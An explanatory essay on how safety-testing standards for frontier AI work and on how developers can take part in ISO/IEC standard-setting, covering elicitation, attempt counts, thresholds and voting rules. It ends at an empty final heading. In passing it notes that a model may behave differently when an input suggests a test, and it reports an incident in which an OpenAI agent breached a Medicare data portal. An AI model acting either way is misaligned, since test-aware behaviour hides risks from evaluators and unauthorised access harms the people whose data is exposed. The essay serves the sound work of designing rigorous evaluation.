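# How AI Developers Can Take Part in Safety-Testing Standards Without Endorsing Weak Ones

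## Safety-testing standards and who writes them

A safety-testing standard is a published set of agreed rules for testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and reporting the results. It applies to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires them. The people who write them work for governments, universities, the companies that train frontier models (developers) and the independent organisations that test models or audit safety practices (evaluators). In late 2026 most of the material for such standards was still guidance, drafts and a European code of practice, so much of the content remained open to debate.

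### The parts of a standard

A safety test needs a stated risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI, lists four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Once a risk is named, testers still need to decide what to measure. Nine countries and the European Union address this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They ask testers to define in advance exactly what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. One of their examples is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. A high score is relevant to weapons risk only if someone can explain how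 an attacker would use the answers. The network wants testers to base that explanation on expert knowledge and on threat models, which are accounts of who might do harm and how.

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a behaviour. A model may fail a task under a plain prompt, then succeed when given rewritten instructions, more computation for reasoning, tools or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents careful elicitation as a guard against underestimating what models can do. The effort needed depends on who might misuse the model. Companies that sign the European code must match those people's abilities, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.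 Testers can also make the opposite error by adjusting their prompts until they fit one particular set of questions. The International Network therefore advises them to tune on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80%, and to report the score on the rest.

A threshold turns the measurement into a pass or a fail. It can be a score, a rate of bad behaviour or a comparison with an earlier model. The European Commission's code leaves much of this choice to the developer, which writes criteria for acceptable risk into its own safety framework. Developers giving evidence to British MPs in 2026 said they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The MPs' report, the Business, Innovation,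 Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the definition of acceptable risk and the independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British safeguards.

The European code requires developers to bring in independent external evaluators. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and the developer does not control its conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply when the model is already proven comparably safe or when the developer has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and found nobody. The code also provides for evaluators to see a model's internal activations and written reasoning, and to test versions with the fewest safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum is a group of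 large developers, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a looser practice in which members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

The last part is the report. The International Network wants it to include the model version, the settings that testers tried and dropped, whether safeguards were on, and the statistical uncertainty of the result. A reader with only the headline score cannot tell whether the model lacked the capability or the tester gave up early.

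### How a dangerous model passes a weak standard

A safety-testing standard is weak if a model can meet it while still posing the risk that the test is meant to find. Such a standard requires too little effort to find the risky behaviour, sets too lenient a threshold, or lacks an independent check.

Suppose a draft standard allows one attempt per test, and a model does something dangerous in 5% of attempts. The test will miss the behaviour 95% of the time, and the model will pass. With *n* independent attempts, the chance of missing it every time is 0.95^*n*.

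| Independent attempts | Chance of missing a 5% behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 59 | 4.8% |

If a behaviour appears in 5% of attempts, testers need at least 59 attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. They need 299 for a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts. Better elicitation can reduce the number needed. If a skilled tester finds a prompt that raises the rate from 5% to 50%, the chance of missing the behaviour in five attempts is only about 3%.

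The figure of 59 holds only if the attempts are independent. If a model always misbehaves on 5% of prompts and never on the others, repeating one prompt 59 times reveals no more than trying it once. The International Network therefore asks for varied test questions as well as several trials of each. It doesn't set a number of trials, but tells evaluators to balance the number against their budget. It also warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. In that case, the rate of misbehavior in the laboratory understates the rate in use, and even 59 varied attempts may be too few.

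Running more attempts does not fix a lenient threshold. If the rule passes any model that misbehaves in fewer than 10% of attempts, a model can misbehave in five of 59 attempts and still pass, and one with a true rate of 5% will pass about 93% of the time. That rate is a nuisance if the misbehaviour is giving clumsy answers, but if it is giving usable instructions for a weapon, it is presumably what the test was designed to catch.

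Even under a strict threshold, where one bad result in 59 is a fail, a developer that runs the test alone and chooses what to report can publish a misleading pass. A company that runs the whole test ten times and publishes the cleanest run has about a 39% chance of a perfect result to show. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that keeps fixing bugs in its test and starting again may be selecting a favorable run without noticing. An outside evaluator with the full logs could see the other nine runs.

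### Standards bodies, governments and industry groups

Formal standards bodies write or approve standards under published rules. For AI, the main ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI where national delegations have equal votes. They work by consensus, which means general agreement with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important group concerned. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a globally inclusive process of this kind high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise. The work is slow, and revisions typically come every five years, which is awkward for rules about testing frontier models. Most of the finished texts are behind a paywall.

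Governments also write testing guidance, alone or in consortia such as the International Network. They can draw on their own testers and need not wait for a worldwide vote. Their guidance is usually voluntary, and some of it is meant only as input to the formal standards process. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, announced a draft of voluntary practices for one kind of test, with comments sought until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* describes a separate project to produce a first draft that the agency will hand over to formal standards development, where it expects no more influence than a typical contributor. NIST intends that draft to be a high-level framework without prescriptive recommendations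 on methods. There is a case for this because testing methods change so quickly, but such a framework would let whoever runs the test choose the number of attempts.

Industry groups made up of developers publish what their members can agree on. The Frontier Model Forum, the obvious example, has published technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, safety measures and outside assessment. Such a group offers the most direct route from a company's testing team to publication. Its documents describe what member firms already do, so they are informative about current practice but a doubtful guide to whether that practice is good enough.

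### How a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct route is through law. Standards bodies publish voluntary texts, which legislators or regulators can make binding by referring to them. Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request, and the presumption takes effect once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Using the standard is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't use it must show compliance by other means, which most companies would rather avoid. If the one-attempt draft became a harmonised standard for the relevant duty, a developer could pass a test that has a 95% chance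 of missing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of attempts, and would still be presumed compliant at the start of any dispute.

The code of practice has a lesser status. Its chairs describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, so a text from ISO and IEC could also gain some weight in Europe this way.

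Australia plans to legislate. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory protections for frontier AI companies under the name "Australian AI Standards". In the vocabulary of standards bodies these are not standards at all, since parliament would enact them and a new regulator would enforce them with penalties. The announcement followed an incident in June in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), sets out six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

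- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The plan did not include draft legislation, a start date or a definition of the companies it would cover. In July, before the government had announced these duties, Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the AI Standards legislation would be introduced in early 2027. A parliamentary committee has since delivered its final report, with 46 recommendations that include embedding evaluators in AI companies with "employee-like access". Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) noted on 2 December that those recommendations do not change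 the law. What an independent evaluation must involve is still undecided. The people who draft the bill or the rules under it will need to define an adequate test, and they are likely to look for a definition in a published testing standard.

Even without legislation, a government department or a bank may refuse to buy a model that does not conform to a named standard. Once the requirement is in a contract, failure to conform is a breach. Sellers of standards advertise this use. One catalogue description of TS 25058, ISO/IEC (2024) guidance on evaluating AI systems, mentions procurement specifications and contract clauses.

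Courts are a less certain route. In a negligence case the question is whether a company took reasonable care, and a standard can serve as evidence of what that care required. Following industry custom is not a complete defence, at least in American law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for sending them out without working radio receivers, although the trade had no general custom of carrying them. A developer that relied on a one-attempt standard might lose on the same reasoning, but only after harm had occurred and someone had sued.

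### Those who know and those who are bound

The companies that a safety-testing standard would bind have much of the knowledge needed to write a good one. Their staff see models before release, know which prompts raise a measured rate from 5% to 50%, and have learned from experience which tests a model can game. Evaluators and government institutes have their own expertise, but the British MPs heard that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access to models, and the AI Security Institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation.

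Developers have begun contributing their expertise to safety-testing standards. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum recommended that NIST's draft draw on practices documented in the forum's own technical reports. This expertise is useful, but companies are also asking that a standard for their conduct start from what they already do. In June 2026, a US committee invited participants to a new project on frontier AI risk management. In the announcement, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the forum's executive director said the standard "will ensure" that such management keeps pace with the technology, though the organisers were still recruiting people to write it.

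Each additional test attempt costs a developer money, and a strict threshold may delay a release. Developers on a standards committee therefore have a stake in the number of attempts, the threshold and the outside check that they help set. Without them, though, the committee may require only one attempt because no member knows how rarely the tested behaviour appears. Joining is also an uncomfortable choice for a developer that wants a stricter standard, because it may argue for 59 attempts, lose, and still be listed as a participant in a standard that requires one.

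## What members, observers and liaisons may do at ISO and IEC

Companies cannot vote at ISO or IEC because the voting members are national bodies, one for each country. Staff of developers and evaluators take part through a national body or an outside organisation that a committee has admitted, and what they may do depends on the route. An engineer may write the clause on the number of attempts without having a say in whether the standard passes. A country can vote against the standard even if it sent nobody to the drafting.

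The rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued in July as a single edition. It took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced the previous edition and three supplements. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), a circular to ISO's members and committees, lists the main changes. Older guides to taking part are now out of date on several of them.

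The joint committee on AI is formally called SC 42. According to ISO, the American national body, ANSI, runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab is its chair until the end of 2027. A committee chair has no vote and must set aside any national position, but judges when a draft is ready for countries to vote on.

### National bodies

A national body has to find out what people in its country think before it votes. The membership manual that ISO issued in the mid-2010s lists industry, government, consumers, labour organisations and researchers among those the body may need to consult. The body usually consults them through a mirror committee, the national group in which companies and others settle the country's votes and comments. If a country has separate ISO and IEC members, a joint committee still accepts only one delegation and one vote from that country.

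Under the ISO/IEC Directives, each national body chooses its status separately for each committee. A P-member (participating member) must vote on every question the committee formally puts to a vote and contribute to meetings. An O-member (observer) receives the committee's documents and may comment on them and attend meetings. It cannot vote on the committee's own business, such as whether to start a project or admit a liaison organisation.

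Every national body may vote on the two drafts that go out to all countries, the enquiry draft and the final draft, including observers (O-members) and bodies that have not joined the committee. Votes from these two groups do not count towards the P-member majority that a draft needs, but they do count towards the limit on negative votes, so they can help to defeat a draft.

A P-member that fails to vote on a proposal, an enquiry draft or a final draft gets a reminder from the central office in Geneva. If it doesn't reply satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. It can ask for its old status back after 12 months. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a P-member with no view can abstain without risking its status.

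Each country has one vote, and at a committee meeting only the head of its delegation, or someone the head has formally designated, may cast it. Danish Standards' *Communicating how to become a member of the ISO work* describes nominated experts as having a right to vote, but under the Directives this can only mean a say in the national position. If four companies on a mirror committee are content with one attempt per test and two evaluators want 59 attempts, the national body cannot split its vote to reflect that. It can vote yes, vote no or abstain, and the Directives encourage abstaining when there is no national consensus or no expert input. A developer that cannot win over its mirror committee may therefore still be able to turn a yes into an abstention.

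### Working-group experts

Experts write the text in working groups. Rossi explains that committees have had to assign every new project to a working group since October 2026, whereas before they could keep a project directly under the committee. P-members and category A liaisons (the most active class of outside organisation) appoint experts individually, but O-members cannot appoint any. A developer whose country only observes the committee must therefore go through an association or persuade its national body to become a P-member, which the body may do at any time.

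These experts act in a personal capacity. If the British national body appoints an engineer who works for an AI developer, she does not speak for Britain in the working group. She can argue for 59 attempts when the British mirror committee prefers one, so her agreement to a compromise does not commit Britain to vote for it. The ISO/IEC Directives do recommend that she keep in close contact with the body that appointed her.

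By contrast, a category C liaison is an organisation that joins a single working group, and its representatives speak officially for it. If the representative of an evaluators' association accepts one attempt, the association has accepted it. An association whose members disagree should therefore settle its view before the meeting.

Working groups decide by consensus and pass recommendations to the parent committee. A convenor runs each group, and one project leader manages the drafting for each project. Whoever proposes a project nominates its leader and the committee appoints them, so the proposer has some influence over who manages the drafting. Convenors and project leaders, like the chair, must set aside national positions.

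A committee may cap the number of experts from each country or liaison. The convenor reports inactive experts from P-members, and the central office removes them if their national body gives no satisfactory answer. That country cannot reappoint them to the same group for a year.

A convenor may also invite a guest to as many as two meetings to supply particular expertise, after notifying the guest's national body. A developer could, for example, attend as a guest to present data on how often a behaviour appears, without joining anything. If the group wants the guest to keep attending, the guest must register as an expert through a national body or a liaison.

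### Liaison organisations

A liaison organisation contributes from outside the national delegations and does not vote. Liaison organisations in every category must be not-for-profit, which excludes developers that are ordinary companies and evaluators that sell their services for profit. These firms can take part through their national mirror committee or through an association that qualifies for liaison. Danish Standards describes the national route as the simplest and quickest.

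Category A is for organisations that contribute to the work of a whole committee. An applicant must be a legal entity with members and be open to members worldwide or across a broad region. It also needs relevant expertise and a process for consulting stakeholders and reaching consensus on what it submits. Industry associations can meet these conditions. ISO/TC 154's *External liaisons* lists the International Air Transport Association and the Digital Container Shipping Association as category A liaisons to a committee on business data. A group that admitted only a few large AI developers would have to show that it met the openness requirement and represented its field.

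Category B is reserved for intergovernmental organisations that want to follow a committee's work. They can read its documents, observe its meetings and send comments.

Category C has fewer entry conditions. The organisation must be not-for-profit, be competent in the subject and have its own consensus process. But the ISO/IEC Directives also state that liaison organisations shall be multinational and have individuals, companies or countries as members. A non-profit evaluator that is a research institute with staff but no members fails the membership requirement for category A and, on a plain reading, for category C too. So the independent testers whose knowledge a committee most needs may have to take part as national experts.

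Few organisations use category C in AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, reports more than 80 liaisons for SC 42, including 19 in category A and two in category C. The total also includes liaisons with other standards committees, which follow separate rules.

To apply, an organisation sends a form to the central office, which checks eligibility and consults the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters. If that body objects, the matter goes to the technical management board, which oversees all technical work. Otherwise the committee votes, and the applicant needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. Committees review their liaisons at least once a year, or at each plenary meeting if plenaries are less frequent. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute about the arrangement, either can end it.

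| Participant | Attend committee meetings | Comment | Help draft | Lead a project | Propose new work | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-member | Yes | Yes | Through experts | Through experts | Yes | All committee ballots |
| O-member | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Enquiry and final drafts |
| Other national body | No | With its vote | No | No | Yes | Enquiry and final drafts |
| Category A liaison | Yes | Yes | Through experts | Through experts | Yes | No |
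| Category B liaison | As an observer | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Category C liaison | As an observer, if invited | In its working group | Through representatives | No | No | No |

An association with Category A liaison status has more influence over the content of a standard than an observing country has. It can propose a project, supply the first draft and nominate the project leader, but it depends on national bodies to approve the result.

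### The request for a liaison's backing

Committees must seek "the full and, if possible, formal backing" of liaison organisations for each document that interests those organisations. This requirement is in the ISO/IEC Directives' rules for category A and B liaisons. The Directives do not require committees to seek the same backing from category C organisations or individual experts. National bodies give their views by voting.

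An association of developers can therefore send experts and comments for two years and still decline to back the text. The clause does not specify what form backing should take, and it does not treat silence as consent. An individual developer has less control, because the association decides through its own internal process whether to give its backing. A company that wants 59 attempts may be in the minority within the association as well.

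Committees should not assume that a liaison's refusal amounts to sustained opposition, the kind of objection that prevents consensus. An association can therefore keep its name off a document without giving the committee grounds to treat it as an obstacle, but its refusal alone does not oblige anyone to change the text. An association that wants a change has to raise its objection in a meeting and maintain it. Its written comments should get the same treatment as those of a national body.

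### From a proposal to a committee draft

An association with category A status can propose a standard, such as one for testing whether a model can help with cyber attacks. So can a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the technical management board or the chief executive of ISO or IEC. The association must justify the project, nominate a leader and provide at least an outline. If the idea is not ready, the committee can study it as a preliminary item, which lapses if no proposal follows within 24 months.

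P-members then vote, normally over 12 weeks, though the chair can shorten the period to eight. O-members and liaisons receive the proposal for information only. The project needs support from two-thirds of the P-members voting. At least five of those voting yes must also commit to providing experts, or at least four if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members. A no vote counts only if the P-member gives a reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is a good one.

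The working group develops the text until it agrees on a working draft. The number of attempts is easiest to change at this stage, because nobody outside the group has yet formed a position on it. The text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. P-members and O-members have eight to 16 weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. There is normally no vote. The secretariat compiles the comments and proposes to discuss them at a meeting, to circulate another draft or to move on to the national vote. If two P-members disagree with a proposal to circulate another draft or move on, the committee has to meet.

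The chair can now skip this stage without a committee decision, a change that Rossi presents as a way to move faster. The convenor or project leader should first consult the experts, and the Directives advise against skipping where it could damage consensus or quality. O-members still lose more from a skip than the experts do, because the experts have already commented in the working group. An O-member has no experts there, so it would first comment formally when the draft was already out for a vote.

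Deadlines add to the pressure. The central office cancels a project that has not reached final approval within 36 months, or has not reached the enquiry vote by six months before that limit. An international standard can get one extension of up to a year. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing from the Japanese Standards Association, explains that the limit also applies to work already under way. Projects over 36 months face cancellation from 5 October, and those with an extension move to the new maximum of 48 months. A committee leader 28 months into a project has a reason to resolve a dispute about test attempts quickly, or to record it and carry on.

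### Consensus and sustained opposition

Before a draft can go to all the national bodies, the chair has to find that the P-members have reached consensus. The ISO/IEC Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, reached by trying to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity.

An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone expressed it at a minuted meeting of the committee, the working group or a similar group. An important part of a concerned interest must also maintain it, and it must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. A complaint made only in a private email does not count, however well founded.

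The committee's leaders decide case by case what counts as a "concerned interest", which is hard to judge. Suppose one developer's engineer insists on 59 attempts while engineers from five other developers accept a single attempt. If the leaders treat developers as the concerned interest, they can reasonably conclude that one dissenter out of six is not an important part of it. That conclusion is harder to defend if every evaluator in the working group also objects, because evaluators are a separate interest and would have to run the tests.

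If the leaders decide that the opposition is not sustained, they record it in the minutes and work continues. If they decide it is sustained, they must try in good faith to resolve it. The Directives state that sustained opposition is not a veto, and the leaders may record it and proceed if resolving it would upset agreement on the rest of the document. The engineer therefore has a right to a hearing and a good-faith attempt at a solution, but the draft may still go forward after one attempt. Opponents can appeal, but only a national body can lodge the appeal.

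This gives the chair and the secretariat a lot of discretion. If they doubt whether there is consensus on a revised committee draft, they may treat approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting as sufficient. In a committee with 30 P-members, all voting, a draft could move to the next stage with ten countries against it. The chair and secretariat must still try to resolve the negative votes, and those countries can oppose the draft again in the national vote.

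### Counting the national votes

The central office sends the enquiry draft to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. From this stage on, voting thresholds decide the outcome, so sustained opposition plays no part. While the vote is open, committees may not formally discuss the draft in official meetings, and members may not circulate their positions through the official IT tools. The ban does not cover private conversations.

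A national body votes yes or no, or abstains. It cannot vote yes on condition that the committee raises the number of attempts. It can vote yes and attach a comment asking for the change, which leaves the decision with the committee's leaders, or it can vote no and give technical reasons. The draft passes if it meets both of these conditions in the ISO/IEC Directives:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
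- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and other national bodies together, are negative.

The count leaves out abstentions. It also leaves out negative votes that come with no technical comments.

Suppose a committee with 30 P-members votes on the one-attempt draft. Nineteen P-members vote yes, eight vote no with technical reasons, and three abstain. Among other national bodies, four vote yes and two vote no. P-member approval is 19 out of 27, or 70.4%, which is above two-thirds. But the draft fails because ten of the 33 votes cast, or 30.3%, are negative, which is more than one-quarter.

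| What happens | P-member approval | Negative votes overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes as cast | 19/27 (70.4%) | 10/33 (30.3%) | Fails |
| Two P-member objectors abstain | 19/25 (76.0%) | 8/31 (25.8%) | Fails |
| Three P-member objectors abstain, or give no technical reasons | 19/24 (79.2%) | 7/30 (23.3%) | Passes |
| The two other objecting bodies vote yes | 19/27 (70.4%) | 8/33 (24.2%) | Passes |

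Opponents can usually block a draft more easily with the one-quarter limit than with the two-thirds rule. If 27 P-members vote, ten must vote no to bring approval below two-thirds. If 33 votes are cast in all, nine negative votes from any countries exceed one-quarter. In the last row, two observer countries that may never have attended a meeting decide whether the draft passes.

An abstention is not counted in the vote totals, so it helps a draft that the country would otherwise have opposed. When a mirror committee is divided, a developer should therefore consider which way its national body is leaning before arguing for an abstention. Abstaining instead of voting yes makes the draft less likely to pass, but if the body is leaning towards no, its abstention could be one of the three that let the draft through.

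A badly written objection can have the same effect. A negative vote with no technical comments is not counted. Explaining how often a single attempt would miss a rare behaviour gives a technical reason, but writing only that the draft "does not reflect current practice" may not. When comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact the national body within two weeks of the close of voting. If they cannot agree, the technical management board takes over.

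If the draft passes and the committee makes no technical changes, the draft goes straight to publication. If the committee does make technical changes, it can put a final draft to a six-week vote under the same thresholds, or first hold another enquiry vote on the revised text. Nobody can make technical changes at the final vote. A comment asking for 59 attempts at that point is kept for the next review, which may be years away because the committee has up to five years to review the first edition of an international standard.

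If an enquiry draft fails, the chair can send out a revised version for another eight-week vote, return the text to the committee for comment, or redirect it to become a Technical Specification. The project can also end if the committee agrees.

### Documents that need fewer votes

A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing, such as AI testing. It may contain requirements. Only P-members vote on it, and two-thirds of those voting must approve it. The one-quarter limit does not apply.

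If the P-members in the example voted the same way on the redirected draft, their 19 votes out of 27 would be enough to publish it as a Technical Specification. The eight P-members who helped to stop it as an international standard could not stop it this time, and the votes of the two other objecting countries would not count. The one-attempt test could still become binding if buyers wrote it into their contracts. Readers could at least tell from the label that the committee considers the subject unsettled or could not agree on a full standard.

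A Publicly Available Specification is meant for urgent market needs and requires only a simple majority of the P-members voting. It too may contain requirements, but it lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it to another kind of document or let it lapse. According to Rossi, committees can no longer turn a failed enquiry or final draft directly into a Publicly Available Specification. Technical Reports also pass by simple majority, but they carry less risk for a developer worried about weak rules because they may contain only information, not requirements or recommendations.

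Committees can also adopt a document that another organisation has published. A P-member, the committee secretariat or a category A liaison may propose one from any source, with the publisher's consent. An organisation such as a consortium can also apply to become a Recognized Submitter, which lets it propose its own documents. It needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and the status initially lasts two years. Both routes are part of a new adoption process that has replaced the fast track.

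Each adoption begins with a four-week ballot on whether to start, which again requires approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. The document then goes straight to the national bodies as an enquiry draft under the usual thresholds, without working-group drafting or a committee draft. An industry group could therefore write a test protocol among its own members and get it to a worldwide vote without outside experts having worked on it.

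National bodies can vote down such a document but have little power to amend it. If their comments show that it needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, unless the owner agreed in advance to move the document to the ordinary process. If the owner ruled that out, a country that likes most of a protocol but objects to its use of a single attempt must accept the whole text or vote against it. A Recognized Submitter can also withdraw its document at any time before publication, which a liaison cannot do with a committee's own draft.

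## Four views on how a developer should take part

Under ISO and IEC rules, a developer can seek a say in its country's vote, supply expertise and leave the voting to others, or stay away and publish its own tests. Some critics would limit that choice, because the resulting standards will bind developers and their rivals. Not all of these views have a detailed defence from someone in frontier AI. Many of the best arguments about voting come from a dispute over whether an American regulator's staff should vote on safety standards for consumer products such as toys.

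### Join and vote

OpenAI takes part in standards work almost everywhere it can. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists its involvement in the ISO and IEC committee on AI, a consortium led by NIST, the Frontier Model Forum and six other groups. The company argues that standards need to be based on "credible evaluation practice". It says practice has taught it, for example, that a report on a frontier model should describe the system, the tools it had, how testers brought out its capabilities, the resources they had and how they checked the result.

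A committee with no testing experience might ask only for a score, and people who have been misled by a score know to write a clause against relying on one alone. OpenAI argues for taking part, but its argument does not cover voting or what the company does when a committee adopts a text it opposed.

In Europe, companies may have little alternative to joining their national standards body. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) quotes the legal scholar Harm Schepel, who writes that companies and other interested parties can take part in European standard-setting only through that body. A company that joins could still abstain.

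US government policy supports voting on standards committees. Circular A-119, guidance from the White House budget office, encourages federal staff on these committees to take part on an equal basis with other members and to vote at each stage unless the law forbids it. Pollitzer and House (2015), in *Final Rule to Amend 16 C.F.R. Part 1031*, cited this guidance to support changing the rules at their own agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which let staff speak in committees but not vote. Three years earlier, GAO, Congress's audit office, had urged the agency to consider a more active role in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012), concluding that letting staff vote could produce stronger standards without compromising the agency's independence.

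Supporters of the change told the agency that members with a vote are often more engaged. The agency added that a committee may vote on dozens of proposals in one meeting, and that staff can make their positions known faster by voting than by writing comments. The commissioners approved the change 5–0 in early 2016, but Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Updates Its Rules on Staff Participation in Voluntary Standards* (2016) says they also told staff to report later on whether voting had been useful and what it had cost.

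A regulator's engineer can vote for a tougher test without losing her employer a sale, but a developer has to pay for every extra attempt. The agency's reasoning therefore applies to developers where it concerns speed and attention, but it gives no reason to expect a company to vote for the stricter option.

Voting is the right choice if a vote can change the outcome and if a developer that loses can still criticise the result without appearing to have approved it. Neither condition is certain to hold. At ASTM International, one of the bodies in which CPSC staff work, a subcommittee can find a negative vote "nonpersuasive" and pass the text anyway. At ISO and IEC, countries vote, and a developer can only argue its case in its national mirror committee. It may argue there for a test that requires 59 attempts, and its country may still vote for one that requires a single attempt.

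### Contribute without a vote

For decades before it changed its policy, CPSC let its staff attend meetings and say whether safety requirements were adequate, but did not let them vote on a standard or formally approve it. It first proposed this rule in 1974. In its regulations on staff involvement, CPSC explains the worry behind such limits, which is that taking part has advantages but might also make the agency appear to favour one group or to have lost its impartiality.

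When the agency proposed to let staff vote, some commenters favored keeping the existing practice of "abstention with comment", in which a staff member abstained and attached her technical objections. This gave the committee her reasons in writing without the agency approving anything. The commenters saw no benefit in adding a vote and feared that it would compromise the agency's objectivity and make other members less candid.

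This is the closest to a full defence of the view, although it was written about product safety, not frontier AI. The agency's reply unintentionally gives it some support. Pollitzer and House point out that staff already give their opinions in meetings, calls and letters before a ballot, so a vote should not fundamentally alter the process. But a member gives up little by abstaining if the committee already knows what she thinks and why.

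The same exchange also gives a developer reason to hesitate. One commenter feared that a negative vote from the agency could destroy the legitimacy of a standard that everyone else supported. Pollitzer and House answer that committees carry on with their work after negative feedback from staff. That was meant to reassure manufacturers, but it also means that a committee can ignore a non-voter's objection. The CPSC can write a mandatory rule if a voluntary standard fails to deal with the risk, but a developer can't. A developer does have test data, and the committee may want it enough to take the developer's advice along with it.

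A frontier AI developer following this view might send an engineer to an ISO working group. She could draft the clause on repeated attempts in a personal capacity, while her company took no part in the mirror committee's decision on the finished text. An association with liaison status could also supply a draft and then decline to endorse the resulting text.

Contributing evidence without voting is better than voting only if drafters act on evidence from people who cannot vote against them, and readers distinguish helping from approving. If a press release lists every organisation that took part, the abstaining developer appears beside the companies that voted yes, and giving up its vote has not set it apart from them.

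### Evaluators and government institutes

An evaluator has another reason not to vote, because it may later have to apply the standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing partly as rigorous third-party evaluation of developers' systems and practices "against relevant standards". Suppose an evaluator votes for a standard requiring 59 attempts, then audits a developer that meets it by running the same prompt 59 times. Repeated runs of one prompt may reveal nothing new, so the evaluator should report that the model passed and that the standard is weak. It might well do so, but it would be criticising a standard it had voted for, and a reader could reasonably wonder how hard it had looked for flaws.

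Evaluators who vote on standards can also have financial conflicts of interest. A clause requiring an outside audit creates work for auditors, so an evaluator that votes for one could gain business, even if the clause is a good idea. An evaluator may also hesitate to vote against developers on the same committee if they are its clients. The European code's test of independence would not detect the first conflict, because it covers an evaluator's ties to the developer and not who wrote the rules.

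Abstaining also has a drawback. Suppose four developers on a mirror committee want one attempt per test and two evaluators want 59. If the evaluators abstain to protect their independence, they can still contribute data to the drafting, but the country's vote will be decided only by developers, who all have an interest in a cheap test. So the case for abstaining seems strongest where another committee member, such as a university or a government institute, will vote for an adequate test.

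Government institutes are in a different position because they speak for the public and, in most cases, do not sell audits. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that they advise their country's national body, and perhaps have one of their staff nominated to a working group. It argues that most national bodies on the ISO and IEC committee are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI. These bodies depend on domestic stakeholders for advice, which could lead to industry capture, in which companies come to control a process meant to serve the public. An institute with its own testers could give the national body advice that does not come from a developer.

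Another option in the paper is to let institutes write standards themselves. Institutes in the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, together with the EU's AI Office, could agree on safety thresholds among a fairly like-minded group and later submit them to ISO and IEC. They would move faster than a worldwide committee, although most would need a wider mandate and more staff. They would also be running tests against thresholds they had written themselves.

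The CPSC dealt with a similar conflict by separating its staff from its commissioners. Staff may vote, but five commissioners decide the agency's position and may reject a standard that staff supported. Under the agency's regulations (CPSC, 2006), involvement in a standards group does not "of itself" imply endorsement of the group's decisions. An official outside the committee must also approve staff participation case by case, and consider whether it would compromise the agency's impartiality.

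A small AI institute may not be able to copy this, because the same few experts might test a model, advise on the standard and brief the minister. Commenters on the CPSC rule worried that manufacturers would not dare to vote against their regulator. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for access to models could face the opposite pressure, and might hesitate to oppose a company whose next model it hopes to test.

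### Stay outside

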